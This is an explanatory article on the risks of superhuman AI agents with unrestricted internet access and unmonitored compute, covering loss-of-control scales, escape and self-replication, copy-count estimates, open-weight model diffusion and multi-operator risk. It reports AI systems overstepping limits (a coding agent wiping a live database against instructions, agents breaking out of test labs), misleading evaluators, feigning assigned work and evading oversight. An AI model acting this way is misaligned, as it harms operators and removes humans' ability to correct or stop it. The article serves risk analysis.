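# Risks of giving a superhuman AI agent unrestricted internet access and unmonitored compute clusters

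## What unrestricted internet access and unmonitored compute mean

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a task over many steps on its own. Businesses already use agents for software engineering, research and customer service. An agent has unrestricted internet access if it can reach any site or service that a person with an ordinary connection could. Compute is short for computing power, usually counted in specialised AI chips or arithmetic operations. It is unmonitored if no developer, cloud provider or government can see or stop what the hardware is doing. A superhuman agent is better than the best human experts at some particular task, and the concern is what might follow if such an agent had both unrestricted internet access and unmonitored compute.

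Suppose a software firm uses an AI agent to find and fix bugs. Under supervision, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. It can open only a short list of websites. The firm logs every command, and somebody can shut the agent down within minutes if the log looks wrong. If the firm then lets the agent open any website and moves it to a compute cluster where nobody reads the log, the same model can reach far more systems, and fewer people would notice if it did.

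*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes an AI system's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the system's surroundings offer, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. Unrestricted internet access and an unmonitored compute cluster are both very large affordances, and permissions lose most of their force when nobody is present to enforce them. The study concentrates on these external factors because specialists disagree about which abilities an AI system would need to cause a disaster and at what level those abilities become dangerous. A government or a company can limit access without settling either question.

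### Why a model can run anywhere

An agent is built around a neural network, a mathematical structure of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the network's score on some task. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) stresses that nobody writes the resulting behaviour as instructions, and nobody can determine it by reading the weights afterwards.

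A trained model's weights are stored as a file. To run the model, an operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it) loads the file into the memory of suitable chips, which then compute an output from an input. This computation is called inference. In an agent, additional software reads the output, carries out any command in it, and feeds the result back as the next input, repeating until the task ends or somebody interrupts it. Any chip cluster (a group of chips wired together to share work) with enough memory and the right software can run the same weights to the same effect, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

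Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running a single copy takes a tiny fraction of that. Many people who could never train a leading model could therefore run one if they had the weights.

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests over the internet to a model running on hardware the developer owns or rents. The developer can inspect this traffic and close accounts. It can do neither when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run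 it where nobody monitors them.

Closed weights can also leave the developer's systems. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from publicly available information, considers both theft of a model and an agent copying out its own weights. Some capability spreads without the weights being copied, through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing models, but it shortens the time during which only a few groups have a given ability.

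### What internet access adds, and what compute adds

An agent without internet access has only its weights, the files in its sandbox and whatever its operator passes along. Internet access lets it look up current information, open accounts, receive and spend money, write to strangers, hire people, and try to break into other people's computers. Several of these abilities have ordinary uses, such as booking travel. But an agent can also combine them, for example by using money it has received to hire people for physical tasks that software cannot do.

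Each additional set of unmonitored chips can run another copy of the agent, with the same skills as the original and no training period. A copy can keep working for as long as the hardware has power, without anyone questioning the expense. More compute can also make each copy better at its work, because current models solve harder problems when they have more computing power for intermediate reasoning steps. One person with the right access can end a run on supervised hardware, but on unmonitored hardware somebody first has to learn that the run exists and find out where it is.

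Every chip has an owner, so in practice "unmonitored" means that the owner does not check what the chips are being used for, or does not disclose it. The term can also apply when an agent's activity is spread across several owners and none of them sees all of it. *Signals in the Noise* mentions agents that work across several platforms with no single organisation overseeing the whole, so that each company sees only a fragment that looks unremarkable.

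Either condition alone leaves a check on the agent. If an agent has unrestricted internet access but runs on its developer's hardware, the developer can still cut the power, and the harm depends largely on how quickly anyone reacts. If an agent runs on a hidden cluster with no connection, it can only affect the outside world through the people who run it. Internet access can also lead to more compute, since an agent with money and an account can rent computers, although the provider might ask questions. *Signals in the Noise* describes a worst-case scenario in which an agent outside its developer's control accumulates compute, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure. An agent would probably struggle to gather much of that without a connection, or to keep it for long while running on a machine that its developer could switch off.

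### Misuse, carelessness and misalignment

Such an agent could cause harm because its operator directs it to, because a careless operator lets it run, or because it acts against its operator.

Misuse means directing an agent to do harm. Some people may do this out of malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that others may come to believe AI systems should be free of human control, perhaps because they have grown attached to one. Supervision matters here because a company that hosts a model can refuse a request or ban a customer, but an operator who runs a downloaded model on private hardware has no host to stop them. Making the agent follow instructions perfectly would not prevent misuse, because it would follow this operator's harmful instructions too.

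A careless operator gives the agent broad access for an ordinary purpose, then stops paying attention. Any harm would be unintended, and no one would be in a position to notice it.

In the remaining case the agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer and operator did not intend. Ordinary training can produce misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, which throughout training had looked the same as learning to collect the coin. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was right without making the answers more accurate.

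An incident can involve both an agent's misbehavior and the excessive access people gave it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites an AI coding system that wiped a company's live database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Somebody had also given the system the power to do so. People disagreed in the same way about the incidents of summer 2026, above all the one in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* attributed it to careless engineers and a system that did as it was told. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) took the same view of a case at Anthropic. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that the AI safety community has largely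 treated these events as a crisis of alignment, and look for a position in between. These views are partly compatible, because weak containment can explain how an agent got out while leaving open why it then did what it did.

The distinction matters most for remedies. Know-your-customer rules, which require sellers such as cloud providers to identify their customers, might deter a criminal, but they do little about a respectable company whose agent has started to misbehave.

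Any of these situations can end in loss of control, in which nobody can reliably correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions vary in strictness. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the wiped database arguably qualifies. It does not qualify under the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* instead proposes a scale with three levels. Deviation causes little harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, from roughly $1.4 billion upwards, but people can eventually contain it, though not easily. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, with extinction as the main example. The level depends on an event's severity (how many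 people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Very roughly, internet access raises the possible severity of an incident, and unmonitored compute raises its persistence.

### Breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration

Newspapers in 2026 used "rogue AI" for quite different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) separates four of them. Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or trickery. Human criminals do this constantly, at a cost that Sourbut puts in the trillions of dollars a year, and defenders mostly manage by finding and repairing weaknesses quickly. Breaking out, in common usage, means that an agent gets past the limits of its own sandbox. Full escape goes further: the agent runs on machines that its developer does not control, typically after self-replicating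 by copying its weights and software to another machine and starting a working copy there. Infiltration from inside suggests an AI system that works against an organisation from a trusted position within it.

When Sourbut wrote, AI agents had already broken in and broken out. Full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

That is somewhat reassuring when agents start out confined, but less so here, because an operator who provides unrestricted internet access and unmonitored compute gives the agent from the start much of what it would otherwise have to escape to get. The agent no longer has to complete the hardest technical steps, and the remaining question is whether it or the person running it uses these resources to cause harm.

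### Capability in December 2026

The leading AI systems are now superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. In July, The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) described AI as surpassing humans in computer security, to the point where very few experts could properly understand a breach. In mathematics, AI systems matched human gold medallists on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 and have gone well beyond that since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this pattern "jagged". Its examples of weakness include counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors during long tasks. Those examples and the report's judgement that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control rest on evidence from before December 2025, so neither can be relied on to describe current systems.

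Unevenness in an agent's skills matters a great deal when the agent is unsupervised. An agent might excel at finding software flaws but fail at earning a steady income, avoiding notice and recovering from a bad decision three weeks into a project. It would pose a different kind of danger from an agent that can do all of these.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theoretical arguments to identify a danger before it appears and the assumptions it depends on, but not to estimate how likely it is. These arguments are also often vague about outcomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* reviewed 130 works but drew only 40 loss-of-control scenarios from them, and only 12 of those were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Estimates of available hardware are firmer. They can give a rough upper limit on how many copies of an agent could run undetected, but they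 don't show how many anyone will choose to run.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 laboratory studies on whether each test measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole ability in question, and carried over to the real world. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They found two studies of autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions, and called the evidence "speculative". No study scored high on carrying over to the real world. For the most dangerous abilities perhaps none ever will, since a fully realistic test would mean allowing the dangerous behavior itself. The models in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old for this field. *A Behavioural Framework for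 Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that researchers mostly study warning signs separately, which leaves open what combination of them should cause alarm.

Investigations of real incidents don't rely on artificial settings. One well-documented case can prove that something is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often it happens. Investigators also need logs, which are more likely to exist on supervised hardware. Agents that already run without supervision provide evidence about those conditions, but mostly from operators who are happy to publicise their agents.

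An absence of known escapes is hard to interpret. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Let *d* be the chance that somebody would have noticed an escaped agent if there were one. Assuming no false alarms, hearing of no such agent should multiply the odds that one exists by 1 − *d*. The odds fall to a tenth of their previous value if *d* is 0.9, but only to nine tenths if *d* is 0.1. On hardware that nobody monitors, *d* is likely to be low.

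## The argument from a copyable human expert with unlimited resources

Many arguments about AI risk begin with a system far more intelligent than any person. A more modest argument begins with a human expert at the top of a field, who has as much money as they want and answers to nobody. It runs like this:

1. A top human expert with unlimited money and no supervision could do grave harm.
2. An AI agent with the same abilities could do anything the expert can do through a computer.
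3. An operator can also copy the agent, run it faster than a person thinks, and run it without rest.
4. So a group of such agents could do grave harm, even if none of them is more intelligent than the best people.

This argument is about what the agents could do, so expecting actual harm also requires a reason to think that someone would direct them to cause it or that they would pursue it against instructions. The argument fits real agents only roughly, because their skills are too uneven for any of them to be a copy of one expert.

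### Why leave out superintelligence

José Luis Ricón examined the usual case for AI risk in *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 post on his blog Nintil. In his summary, people will build very capable systems, some of these will have aims that conflict with human survival, and those systems will win. Ricón complained that writers on AI safety had said a great deal about the first two claims and little about how a system would win. Their explanations tended to rely on advanced nanotechnology, a system that keeps redesigning itself to be smarter, or an ability to persuade anyone of anything. Some thought an explanation unnecessary, because a sufficiently intelligent system would find a route that people cannot imagine. Ricón doubted this too, arguing that physicists know roughly what is possible and that anyone can predict such a system would start by gathering resources and protecting itself.

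He therefore assumed that these three abilities were impossible, and kept only fast reactions, perfect memory and superior planning. He imagined Google's workforce if everyone in it could share thoughts directly, remember everything and think 100 times faster. He concluded that, given enough time, that organisation could threaten humanity's survival. His imagined system plans better than people can, so it goes somewhat beyond a copied human expert, and he simply assumed that it had a harmful goal. Even so, his essay removes the most common reason for dismissing the subject, that the scenarios sound like science fiction.

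### How many copies

The best-known version of the argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagines the first AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Whoever trained it could then use the training hardware to run a great many copies. His estimate goes as follows:

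- Training takes about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations.
- Running one copy takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year each.

That would be 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on how to run more copies on the same chips.

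Karnofsky compares a large set of AI systems without bodies to a hypothetical population on another planet. Its people are highly skilled, rival Earth's population in size, are growing quickly in number, and are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about the AI systems for the same reason.

The figure of 300 million is shaky. Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a yardstick, and a tenfold error in either input changes the answer tenfold. Ricón objected that memory is also a limit, because chips must hold a model's weights in memory to run it quickly. By his account, the 1,024 chips that trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could do enough arithmetic to run roughly 100,000 copies of it but had enough memory for only about 90. Even after allowing for a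 hundredfold improvement, he came nowhere near hundreds of millions. However, his count gives every copy its own set of weights. In practice, one set can serve many tasks at once, with a smaller amount of extra memory for each, so memory probably lowers Karnofsky's figure by much less than this example suggests.

A later estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), starts from actual use. It puts the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. If a person's working day of thought comes to 240,000 tokens, that output matches 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from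 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only work that the model could do. A calculation based on the human brain gives about 100,000 workers for the same hardware. The number is therefore very uncertain, but even 100,000 workers would make a very large organisation. An unmonitored cluster would be much smaller than OpenAI's fleet, and how much smaller depends on how much hardware escapes oversight.

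In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and suggests that if 50 million such people appeared somewhere in about 2027, a competent national security adviser might call it the most serious threat in a century. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) similarly projected that a leading company would be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power.

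Both scenarios assume more capable AI than the expert-copy argument needs. Amodei's geniuses are smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, and the forecast describes superintelligent systems. The scenarios are therefore poor evidence that human-level ability would be enough, but the points about copying and speed would still apply to a system no better than one good engineer.

### What 10,000 copies could get done

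Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies at 10 times human speed. A week has 168 hours, and the copies work through all of them:

10,000 × 10 × 168 = 16.8 million hours of work a week

At 40 hours each, 420,000 people would be needed to supply the same amount.

Some parts of a project, however, cannot be hurried by thinking. Cells take time to grow, and a supplier may take a week to deliver. Let *w* be the share of a project's original duration spent on this kind of waiting, and let *S* be how many times faster the agents do everything else. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

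1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*S*)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. However large *S* becomes, the project can never go more than 1/*w* times faster. If a tenth of the project must wait on the physical world, it can go at most ten times faster.

For example, a project might take 100 people ten years, including one year of waiting. The copies supply 4,200 times as many working hours as the 100 people. If the work divides perfectly, they finish the nine years of work in less than a day, but the project still takes a year because they can't shorten the wait. Ten times as many copies would save less than a day more.

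The limit is severe for anything that involves laboratories, factories or officials. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) predicts that physical research will advance less than digital research by 2030, and notes that any drug approved through clinical trials by then is already in development. Computing power can limit even digital work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI researchers made of software would compete with their experiments for chips. If their ideas were no better than the best human researchers' ideas, a laboratory would do better to run no copies and use the computing power for experiments.

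Breaking into computer systems involves much less waiting, because the target is software and responds in fractions of a second. Amdahl's law also limits only how fast a single project can go, so the 420,000 workers' worth of hours could be spread across thousands of projects at once, most of which might fail without much loss to the operator. The argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and fraud, and weakest for new weapons or industries.

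The writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the mistaken belief that thought alone can solve problems that require experiments. Ricón considers this a good argument, but replies that an agent could earn money online, rent premises and employ people to run the experiments. This would be slow, and the danger would be that nobody noticed until late.

### Money and scientists: the case of Aum Shinrikyo

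The hardest case for the argument, which depends on brilliant or rich people being dangerous, is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and millions of dollars it was willing to spend on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Supervision was also weak. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

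That attack killed 14 people. The biological programme appears to have killed nobody, although *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025), a review of a different cult's crime, counts ten attempts by Aum Shinrikyo. Most of what is known about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with key members. The cult probably never had an effective biological agent, and Bleek thinks it would have failed at several later stages even with one. Its leader came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste time.

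One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. The cult's chief biologist had studied viruses but lacked hands-on experience with bacteria. Danzig and colleagues suggested that biological weapons need more of this skill than chemical ones do. But *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* notes that other scholars think all scientific work depends on tacit knowledge, and that one of them thinks even using a bread machine does.

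Aum had thousands of members but failed to carry out a successful attack with a pathogen, which is evidence that money, staff and some scientific training are not enough. This is weaker evidence about what a top expert could do, because the cult didn't have one. The anthrax letters of 2001 are closer to that case. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022) describes them as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, and reports that investigators traced them to a US bioweapons researcher who had stolen a sample from his own laboratory. However, he also had a laboratory and trained hands, which a software copy of him would lack.

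Amodei worries that an AI system could narrow that gap by guiding an unskilled person through a process lasting weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. He says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Models have improved a great deal since, but a person still has to carry out their advice.

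Bleek warns against generalising from one very odd case. The cult was often inept and had a short attention span, and a more careful group might do better. Still, the worst of these attacks killed 14 people. History shows that experts and well-funded groups can commit murder on that scale, but the claim that one could kill millions goes well beyond this evidence.

### Does "unlimited resources" assume the conclusion?

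Anyone with unlimited money, equipment and staff would be dangerous, even with ordinary intelligence, because they could hire experts. Simply granting an agent these resources assumes most of the conclusion, so the argument must include an account of where they come from.

For Karnofsky, the resources come from the developer, who already has the hardware used for training. When he posted the Cold Takes essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that a developer might have rented that hardware and spent its whole budget on training. The reply was that a company whose system turned out to be transformative could probably raise the same sum again, and that as costs fell, someone would soon be able to afford twice the necessary computing power.

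This is plausible for a leading AI company, but an unsupervised agent has only what its operator provides and what it can earn or steal. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that having GPT-5 do an hour of a software engineer's work cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At that price, the 16.8 million weekly hours in the example above would cost between $17 million and $168 million a week, which nearly no one except large companies and governments could afford. But a September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. One year at that rate would cut the weekly cost to between $1.3 million and $13 million.

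The cost of running each copy therefore matters greatly. *Counting AGIs* (2024) argues that human-level systems would hardly change the world at first if they were expensive to run, but that a hundred million cheap ones, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

Money also buys less than the argument implies. The essayist Curtis Yarvin asked whether superintelligent advice could help a villain take over the world, and pointed out that even someone as rich as Jeff Bezos cannot easily turn wealth into political power. Ricón agrees that large social processes are too noisy for even a very intelligent system to steer reliably, and that financial markets may have few easy fortunes left. But he thinks Yarvin asked the wrong question, because a person who follows an adviser's plan still works at human speed and has to coordinate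 with other people, while an agent that carries out the plan itself avoids both problems.

The argument is therefore better stated with a specific amount of resources than with "unlimited" ones. It then depends on how much computing power and money an unsupervised agent could get, which can be measured.

### Are identical copies as good as an organisation?

An organisation of 420,000 people includes engineers, accountants, negotiators and technicians, who know different things and disagree with one another. Ten thousand copies of a virologist all have the same expertise, so their total working hours don't measure whether they have the mix of skills a large project needs.

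However, copies can learn different subjects, as the original expert would have done if a project required it. Only one copy has to learn each subject, because that copy can then be duplicated. Amodei expects developers to train groups of copies for particular tasks. Ricón adds that a general system can use narrow, specialised software where that works better. All of this takes time and computing power, so the 420,000 figure overstates what the copies could do more in their first week than in their first year.

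Shared mistakes are harder to remove. Copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots, so if the original overlooks a flaw in a plan, a thousand copies checking the plan may too. A human organisation with about as many reviewers would be more likely to include somebody who notices the flaw.

However, human organisations lose much of their effort to meetings, turnover and office politics, which is why Ricón gave his imaginary Google the ability to share thoughts. A reader of Karnofsky's forum post suggested that even small differences between the goals of powerful AI systems might break up their cooperation. The reply was that nobody knows, but that systems built by very similar processes have at least a reasonable chance of sharing goals or finding it easy to coordinate. The chance is presumably higher for exact copies of one model, although copies given different instructions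 could still work against each other.

### An agent without a body

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Ricón quotes, argues that an AI system without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". It might instantly design a better chip, but somebody would still have to build the factory, bring in the materials and supply the power.

Amodei answers that AI systems could take control of existing robots or pay people to act for them. He adds that people already do a great deal of work for someone they have never met. Remote employers and online customers, for example, get their orders carried out without being physically present. Karnofsky makes a similar case, and his comparison with another planet mainly answers this objection.

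These replies show that an agent can affect the physical world, but Ricón concedes that it probably can't do so without people. He writes that without exotic technology, an AI system needs either human cooperation or a considerable number of general-purpose robots, and he doubts that anyone could develop good robots without trial and error by experts on site. An agent that depends on people also has a reason not to harm them indiscriminately, which is why Ricón thinks a deadly pandemic would not be its first move. The people it hires are also a risk to it, because any of them might become suspicious and talk.

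An agent's dependence on people is a much weaker safeguard against misuse, because an operator who wants to do harm can provide the physical labor, bank account and legal identity the agent needs.

A related objection is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky admits this would make things harder for the AI systems. He thinks they could get around it by persuading human allies to rent servers for them, or by appearing to do their assigned work while doing something else, though they wouldn't need to do either if they already had unmonitored hardware.

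### Ability and motive

Most people who could do great harm don't want to. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone capable of releasing a plague is probably highly educated, disciplined and employed, with a lot to lose, while the people who most want to kill strangers usually lack the skill and patience it requires. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, but they are rare.

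An agent for hire gives people access to skills they don't have. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt mass murder if they had the means. Among 10,000 people with the necessary skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, or less if skilled people are unusually peaceful. If 100 million people can hire an agent with that skill, the expected number is 100.

Amodei thinks the best objection to this is that many violent people are impulsive and may not want to spend months on a complicated project, even with expert help. A biological attack could also infect the attacker, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies that many of them have. The rarity of such attacks lends this some support: *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that bioterrorism makes up only 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. But few people have had the skill to carry one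 out, so the low figure could reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of interest. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as the ability becomes widespread, but he considers the risk serious over several years and millions of potential users.

A misaligned agent could cause harm without a malicious customer, but something would have to make it act badly. Karnofsky sets aside what that might be and asks only what would happen if AI systems did turn on people. Amodei rejects the view that training will inevitably produce a system that seeks power. He thinks it more likely that training sometimes produces strange behaviour nobody intended, and that a small part of this will be persistent and destructive. If so, copying makes the problem worse, because every copy of a model starts with the same defect. The number of operators and their aims partly determine whether well-behaved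 AI systems could hold the others in check.

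## The argument from many operators and no supervision

A government has only one organisation to watch when a single company runs a powerful agent, but if a thousand unrelated operators run the same agent on hardware in dozens of countries, safety depends on all of them, including the worst. This holds even if the agents are no more capable than those in the last section and most of the operators are careful.

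### The chance of at least one failure

Let *p* be the probability that an operator's agent does serious damage in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The operator gets through the year without such a failure with probability 1 − *p*. If failures are independent, the probability that all *n* operators get through is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

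Suppose *p*, each operator's chance of failure in a year, is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 100 operators, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. To reduce the chance to 1% with 1,000 operators, each would have to be about a hundred times less likely to fail.

Real operators differ in how careful they are, and a few reckless ones can account for most of the risk. Suppose 990 operators each have a 0.01% chance of failure per year and the other ten each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 46%. Making the 990 careful operators perfectly safe would lower it only to about 40%.

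The formula leaves out how long a failure lasts, which is where supervision matters most. A thousand operators, each with a 0.1% chance of failure per year, have one failure a year on average. If somebody stops each failure within an hour, one is in progress for about an hour a year. If each lasts six months because nobody is watching, at least one is in progress roughly 40% of the time.

Nobody knows how many unsupervised operators there are. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. But one operator can run many agents, and many of the agents would run on services whose owners can watch them.

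### When operators share a model

The assumption that operators fail independently is doubtful, because many of them use the same few models, and copies of one model share its flaws. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 operators fail in the same year or none does. The chance of at least one failure in a year then drops from 63% to 0.1%, but the average is still one failure a year, because a thousand would happen at once. Security teams that could handle one incident a year might be helpless against a thousand in a week.

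Reality is probably somewhere in between, since operators give their agents different tools and instructions. One failure can also make others more likely, for instance if an agent leaks another company's passwords, or if bad habits pass between agents, as cheating has in laboratory experiments. But a well-publicised failure may make other operators more careful.

### How quickly strong models reach new operators

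For *n* to be large, many people need a capable model, and most would get one by downloading its weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the release date of each major open-weight model with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release. Several earlier flagship models were also two to six months behind.

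The lag has been longer in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used short security tasks and simulated company networks with no active defenders. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap was broadly unchanged. On three new, better-protected networks, Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, though neither model completed the hardest network.

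These estimates may understate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not.

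Not everyone who has a model's weights can run them. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers and some engineering skill, so companies can use them before hobbyists can. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the best models within a year. The number of possible operators at a given level of ability therefore keeps growing long after the first release.

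Defenders can use the delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similarly strong abilities.

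### How things could go wrong

The most obvious danger is deliberate misuse by the worst operator. Safeguards at 999 careful companies don't stop a thousandth operator who has downloaded a model and removed its restrictions. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but others have found similar weaknesses. AISI reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two earlier open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks.

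Good behaviour by the leading companies is therefore not enough. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei proposes assume that bad actors don't have the model weights. The worst operator might be a government. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* says that it is easy to be disproportionately afraid of terrorists, and that a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people is a greater worry.

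Other operators will cause accidents. Even an agent that makes a destructive mistake only once in a million actions can be expected to make three or four a year if it takes 10,000 actions a day. Careful operators keep backups and require a person to approve anything irreversible, but the least careful do neither and may not discover the damage until someone outside their organization reports it.

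Harm can also occur when every agent does exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose a supplier's agent raises prices when orders speed up, and a customer's agent orders more when prices rise, to stock up before they rise further. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they can drive up both prices and orders until somebody intervenes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last setting, no single organisation's controls can cover a failure that arises between agents. The formula above misses these failures because it counts operators and not the connections between them. A thousand operators form 499,500 possible pairs,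 and ten times as many operators form about a hundred times as many pairs.

Competition may steadily reduce supervision. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observes in *Lessons from the hacks* (2026) that AI companies have strong incentives to keep growing in an extremely competitive market. Their customers face similar pressure. AISI estimates that a long hacking exercise cost roughly $85 with one leading closed model, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. If an engineer's time costs $50 to $100 an hour, ten minutes of checking the cheapest run would cost $8 to $17, several times the cost of the run. A firm that skips the check can undercut one that doesn't, at least until something goes wrong. The risk of lawsuits and lost customers discourages this, but it does little to deter an operator whom nobody can identify.

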